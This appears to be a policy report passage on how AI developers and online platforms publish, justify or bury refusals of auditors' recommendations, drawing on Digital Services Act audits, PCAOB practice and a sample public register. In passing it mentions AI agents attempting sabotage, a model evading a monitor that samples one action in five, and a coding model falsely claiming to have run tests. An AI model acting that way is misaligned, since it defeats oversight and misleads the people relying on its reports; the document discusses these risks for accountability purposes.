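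Access limits verification more than money does, because an outsider usually needs to see confidential material to verify a change in training data or internal monitoring. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

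The reliability of a verified label depends on what the verifier had access to. If the developer selects the logs that a verifier sees, the verifier can check those logs but can't rule out a problem elsewhere. Publishing the method next to the label, such as "the verifier read documents that the company selected" or "the verifier ran 300 new cases on the released model", would let readers judge how reliable the label is.

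There are ways to widen access without giving away secrets. Gomez and colleagues discuss different levels of access, time limits, and clean rooms, which are secure environments where auditors can inspect material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. That would save time, but the verifier would also have to check the AI's work.

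Outside verifiers need independence as well as access. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. An internal audit team is less independent, so it makes sense for it to check the minor items and for outsiders to check the critical ones.

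## Publishing refusals and the reasons for them

OpenAI did not act on 11 gpt-oss recommendations. It published its reasons for declining 3 of them, though no rule required it to. Some other fields have rules for disclosing refusals. The European Union requires large online platforms to explain their refusals publicly, the US audit regulator publishes certain criticisms that a firm fails to fix in time, and internal auditors must report the most dangerous refusals to the board.

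### Comply or explain in the Digital Services Act

A comply-or-explain rule lets an organisation refuse a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online safety, applies such a rule to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works in four steps:

1. At least once a year, the company pays an independent auditor to check whether it meets its duties under the Act. The auditor rates each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative.
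2. Where the rating is not positive, the auditor recommends what the company should do and, where applicable, by when.
3. Within one month, the company adopts an implementation report. Article 37(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires it to set out the measures it will take, justify each refusal, and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
4. The company publishes the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

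A company that refuses a recommendation and explains why has complied with Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, but the European Commission can still fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it has breached the duty the recommendation concerns. Publishing no report is itself a breach of the Act.

The European Commission also prescribes templates for the reports, so that the public can compare companies. Each entry has separate spaces for the planned measures, their timing, the reasons for any refusal and the alternatives, so readers can see when a company has left one almost empty.

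### X's refusal to assess its recommender systems

The social network X received its first audit from FTI Consulting in August 2024. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted several small requests. It repaired a faulty route through its contact pages, promised to remove the word "might" from its explanations of why users see an advertisement, and agreed to add to its terms of service a short description of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts to show each user.

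FTI also made a much larger request about the same algorithms. It gave X a negative rating for its assessment of risks to society, and advised X to carry out a full risk assessment of each recommender system and monitor the risk continuously. It also wanted X to assess its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) explains that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts online could also create risks.

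X refused the whole entry. It argued that the Commission was already investigating its compliance with this article, that the article's meaning was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's decision. It wrote "Not applicable" under alternative measures. X repeated this argument word for word to refuse FTI's advice on reducing risks, which included testing whether safeguards worked, checking users' ages, and detecting and labelling AI-generated media.

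Waiting for the regulator can be sensible, because a company might rebuild its age checks to suit an auditor and learn a year later that the Commission wants a different system. The argument is much weaker for a risk assessment. The Act explicitly requires platforms to analyse their recommender systems, and the Commission was unlikely to want X to do less of this analysis. Albert also considers X's reason a weak excuse.

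A later case suggests that FTI's advice was close to what the Commission wanted. The Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the failings the Commission listed included an inadequate assessment of how the company's recommender and advertising systems spread illegal products.

X gave more informative reasons for refusing a separate recommendation on age verification. It argued that minors were a very small proportion of its account holders, that the Commission was preparing guidelines, and that the Act prohibits requiring platforms to collect extra personal data to identify minors. Readers can check each of these claims. They learn little from "the regulator is investigating", because X could have given that reason for refusing any advice, good or bad, on the articles under investigation.

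### How the refused items disappeared

X changed auditors before the next round. Its new auditor, the accountancy firm BDO, gave no opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including those on assessing and reducing risks. BDO explained in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) that it had not seen enough of the documentation behind the Commission's case to design proper tests.

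Because BDO gave no opinion on these duties, it made no recommendations about them, and X had none to respond to. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) has ten entries, none of which contains a recommendation, so the share implemented would be 0/0, which is undefined. Within a year, the advice on recommender systems was no longer in the public follow-up record, although nobody had implemented it, withdrawn it or shown that it was wrong.

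The advice on age verification disappeared for a different reason. FTI had rated X negative on protecting minors. BDO assessed the same duty and gave no negative ratings on the duties it assessed. X's new implementation report has no entry for this duty, which implies a positive rating. X may have improved its controls, or the two auditors may have interpreted the duty differently. The report doesn't explain the change, because X only has to follow up on ratings below positive.

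X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to rotate them to protect independence. BDO was open about the gap and gave X a negative overall opinion because of it. But Albert points out that BDO belongs to an industry group whose guidance tells auditors to withhold opinions in many such cases, so X could have predicted the result. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

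Withheld opinions can also make the industry's results look better. KPMG (2026) reports that negative ratings fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The three ratings add up to 100% in each round, so the figures seem to exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. When a duty moves from "negative" to "no opinion", the negative share falls even if the company changes nothing.

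The Act could prevent such disappearances by requiring companies to carry every refused recommendation forward until an auditor closes it and gives a reason. A new auditor could still disagree with the old one, but would have to do so in public. The Act should also require a check on companies' reasons for refusing, because auditors may not review them. BDO stated that it had not examined X's implementation report and gave no assurance about it.

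### Audits that returned to earlier findings

Google kept EY as the auditor for its second audit, which covered five services, including YouTube and Google Search. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY rated 21 duties negative and 26 positive with comments. Google fixed 16 of these 47 findings during the audit, including 9 of the negative ones that dated from the first year. EY made no recommendations for those 16, so the implementation report has no entries for them.

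This makes Google's follow-up record look worse than the work it did. When Google published the report, it had fully dealt with 8 of the 31 findings that received recommendations, or 26%. Including the 16 earlier repairs raises the figure to 24 of 47, or 51%. Google preferred a third figure, that it had complied with 94% of its 352 audited duties, but this gives a missing translation of one set of terms the same weight as a failure to reduce risks to society.

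The report also includes a recommendation that YouTube neither accepted nor refused. EY advised YouTube to consider letting desktop users without a YouTube channel report illegal content directly from the page. YouTube answered that it was considering this and would decide how far a change was "necessary and appropriate", since those users could already use a form in its help centre. A count of outright refusals would miss this entry. A company that has not decided within the month should have to give a date for its decision. Here, EY's suggested deadline of 28 February 2026 served as that date.

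The latest round has a clearer example of an auditor re-examining a refusal. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. The company argued that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second time in a row. Pornhub's reasons deserve consideration, since people can easily move to another site. The public now has both those reasons and an independent judgement of them, which it lacks for most of X's refusals.

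OpenAI will soon be subject to the same rules. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties for ChatGPT. X published its first audit about 15 months after its duties began, and on that timetable OpenAI would publish its first in spring 2028. The audits will be a limited check on AI safety. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they will cover ChatGPT's search function. An audit of search would not examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents or tests an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

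### Publishing only what a firm fails to fix

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Some of its criticisms concern a firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should prevent bad audits. As enacted, section 104 of the law treats these criticisms as follows:

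1. The PCAOB sends them to the firm in a part of the inspection report that stays private.
2. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to address them.
3. The PCAOB decides whether the firm has done enough. If it has, the criticisms stay private.
4. If it has not, the PCAOB publishes them, although the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the decision.

A firm therefore has a reason to finish the work on time, and a regulator judges whether it has done so. This is a stronger check than the Digital Services Act's, under which the company reports on its own progress.

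The process can take much longer than a year. In October 2011, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from a report dated May 2008, 41 months earlier. This was the first time it had done so to one of the four largest firms. The case shows that the PCAOB was willing to embarrass a powerful firm, but not how many other firms fixed problems because they feared the same treatment. Outsiders cannot easily study the successes because the criticisms that firms fix remain private.

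For the same reason, outsiders can't calculate what share of recommendations a firm has implemented. If the PCAOB publishes two criticisms of a firm, it may have made only those two, or it may have made thirty and the firm resolved the rest. Keeping resolved criticisms secret is reasonable if it persuades firms to cooperate, but it makes the number of published criticisms a poor basis for ranking firms.

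A 12-month delay would be too long for most advice to AI developers, who could release several new models before the public learned of an unsolved problem. A limit of 90 days or the next major release, whichever comes first, would fit the pace of the work better. The reviewer could extend the limit for a long project, such as rebuilding a data centre's access controls, and announce the extension publicly.

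### Signed risk acceptance

A company can also refuse a recommendation without anyone taking responsibility. An engineer says there is no time, a manager agrees, and the item stays open until people forget it. A signed risk acceptance instead records a decision by a named person with the authority to leave the risk in place.

For the request to monitor every action of a developer's AI agents, the document might state that:

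- the monitoring software inspects only one action in five, so it could miss an attempt at sabotage;
- full coverage would cost more computing power than the company is willing to spend this year;
- as a partial substitute, the software inspects every action by agents that can reach the model's weights;
- the chief security officer accepts the remaining risk until 1 September, when the acceptance expires.

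A refusal's expiry date matters because the reasons for refusing can stop being true. Computing may become cheaper, or a new model may be much better at avoiding the monitor. Once the refusal expires, the company has to implement the recommendation or have someone sign the refusal again.

The signer may still accept too much risk. Under Standard 11.5 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards, a chief audit executive who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation's own limits allow must discuss it with senior management. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the executive must take it to the board. Internal auditors are not responsible for resolving the risk themselves, and the procedure does not make the refusal public.

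The standard works only if the company has set a limit that someone can compare with the risk. "We have a low tolerance for sabotage" is too vague. The limit should also apply to the total risk. Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1% annual chance of a serious security failure, and five managers each sign off on a separate risk of 0.5%. Each risk is within the limit, but together they come to about 2.5%, which only someone who sees all five documents would notice.

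An outside reviewer needs to be able to contact the board directly, because the executives who control its access may also have signed the acceptance. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. Without these protections, a reviewer may not challenge an acceptance for fear of losing the next assignment.

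Charnock and colleagues apply a form of comply or explain to evaluators' access as well. If an evaluator asks for more information, the developer should either provide it or give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. This helps with escalation, because a reviewer needs to see the evidence to tell a board whether a risk is within its limits.

### The case for confidentiality

Security is the best argument for keeping some refusals private, because publishing a refusal describes a weakness that still exists. Publishing a finished repair carries less risk, since the weakness is usually gone.

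Confidentiality can also encourage candour. Employees may be more willing to tell a reviewer about a failed safeguard if they expect the company to have time to repair it before the failure becomes public. Reviewers may soften advice they know will be published. The PCAOB's private period addresses both concerns, though it also protects firms from public criticism they may deserve.

Legal exposure is a more doubtful reason for not publishing a refusal. After an accident, a signed refusal could help a court establish that the company knew about the danger. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to sign nothing, or to ask reviewers to give their most serious advice orally. Albert thinks auditors withhold opinions during Commission investigations partly out of a similar fear, that a later decision might contradict those opinions and expose the auditors to legal challenges. But a company that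 knowingly leaves other people at risk should expect to answer for it. If the law treated a missing record as worse than a reasoned refusal, companies would have less to gain from silence.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive information, and respond if a court or regulator demands the records. This can't remove the legal risk, but it can stop them from negotiating over a finding after they know how damaging it is.

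### The edit to METR's post

Readers can lose a lot of information through a small edit that has no obvious connection to security. METR had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review for approval under a nondisclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between OpenAI's confidential early draft and the published paper.

The comparison concerned the request for clear criteria, so readers lost evidence about the item on which METR and OpenAI disagreed. Readers can't tell whether the draft contained criteria that OpenAI later removed or the difference was trivial.

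Readers know that something is missing, roughly what it concerned, who asked for the change and why, and that METR's conclusions stayed the same. That is far better than an undisclosed edit. It would be better still if OpenAI had needed to give a reason related to the content, since "this comes from a draft" could apply equally to a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes a narrower rule, under which companies could redact findings and evidence only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. OpenAI might have argued that the draft was intellectual property, but a comparison of two explanations of a safety threshold would be a weak example of that. The time limit would also have forced OpenAI to release the text eventually or justify a new redaction.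 The letter doesn't specify the limit's length, so a company could delay release for ten years and still satisfy its wording.

### What a company can publish about a refusal

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act also allows a company to remove material from its public reports if publication could reveal confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. The company must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for each removal. In its 2025 report, Google replaced one passage with a note that the missing content was personal data, so readers could tell that the gap was probably harmless without seeing the data itself.

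A developer could describe a refused security recommendation in the same way. Suppose a reviewer finds that contractors share one password to a server that holds copies of a model's weights, and the developer declines to replace the login system before a release. It could describe the item at three levels of detail:

| Public description | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|
| "Replace the shared contractor password on the backup server" | Where the weakness is and how to use it |
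| "Tighten contractors' access to model weights" | Which people and systems to target |
| "Internal security" | That a weakness exists somewhere |

The third description is vague, but the developer can still publish the severity rating, the refusal, the name of the person who accepted the risk, the expiry date, and whether the reviewer agrees with the decision. None of these reveals the password. The board and any regulator should receive the full entry.

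Attackers can learn even from the vague version that the company has at least one serious unsolved security problem, though most capable attackers probably assume this already. If the reviewer thinks the entry would be dangerous, the company could delay publishing it for a fixed period but still count it in the published total. Readers who saw a total of 20 recommendations but only 19 descriptions, for example, would know that one was missing.

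Companies often redact too much when they alone decide what is sensitive, so the reviewer should be able to say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction. Some weaknesses are safe to describe before they are fixed. Anthropic, for example, let METR publish its advice on gaps in the monitoring of Claude Code.

### A one-page public register

A developer could put all this information in a single table and update it every three months. Scott and Jahangir describe the European reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people use them. A short table with links to the longer documents would spare readers much of the work of searching through them.

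The reviewer would write the recommendation and set its severity, the developer would give the status and the reason, and the verifier would write the last column. Nobody could delete a row. If the developer changed reviewers or retired the model, the new reviewer would decide whether the item still mattered and record why. When the risk acceptance for a refused item expired, the item would stay in the register with a new signature or a new status.

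Here is such a register for an invented developer on 1 March 2027. The developer received three recommendations, implemented one and declined two, so its implementation share is 33%.

| Item | Severity and who set it | Status | Reason | Accountable person | Date | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the coding model from claiming to have run tests that it never ran | Major; set by the reviewer | Implemented | Not needed | Ana Ruiz, head of model training | Closed 12 February 2027; expires at the next major release | The reviewer ran 300 new cases on the released model and found no false claims |
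| 2. Monitor every action of internal AI agents | Critical; set by the reviewer. The developer argued for "major" | Declined; risk accepted | Too much computing power. The developer monitors every action by agents that can reach model weights, and one in five of the rest | Tom Okafor, chief security officer | Signed 20 February 2027; expires 1 September 2027 | Internal audit confirmed the coverage. The reviewer considers the substitute inadequate and has told the board |
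| 3. Internal security (details withheld until 1 June 2027) | Critical; set by the reviewer | Declined; risk accepted | The recommended repair would interrupt a service that customers rely on. A replacement system is due in May | Tom Okafor, chief security officer | Signed 20 February 2027; expires 1 June 2027 | The reviewer read the full entry, agrees that the details are sensitive, and accepts the delay. Nobody has tested the replacement |
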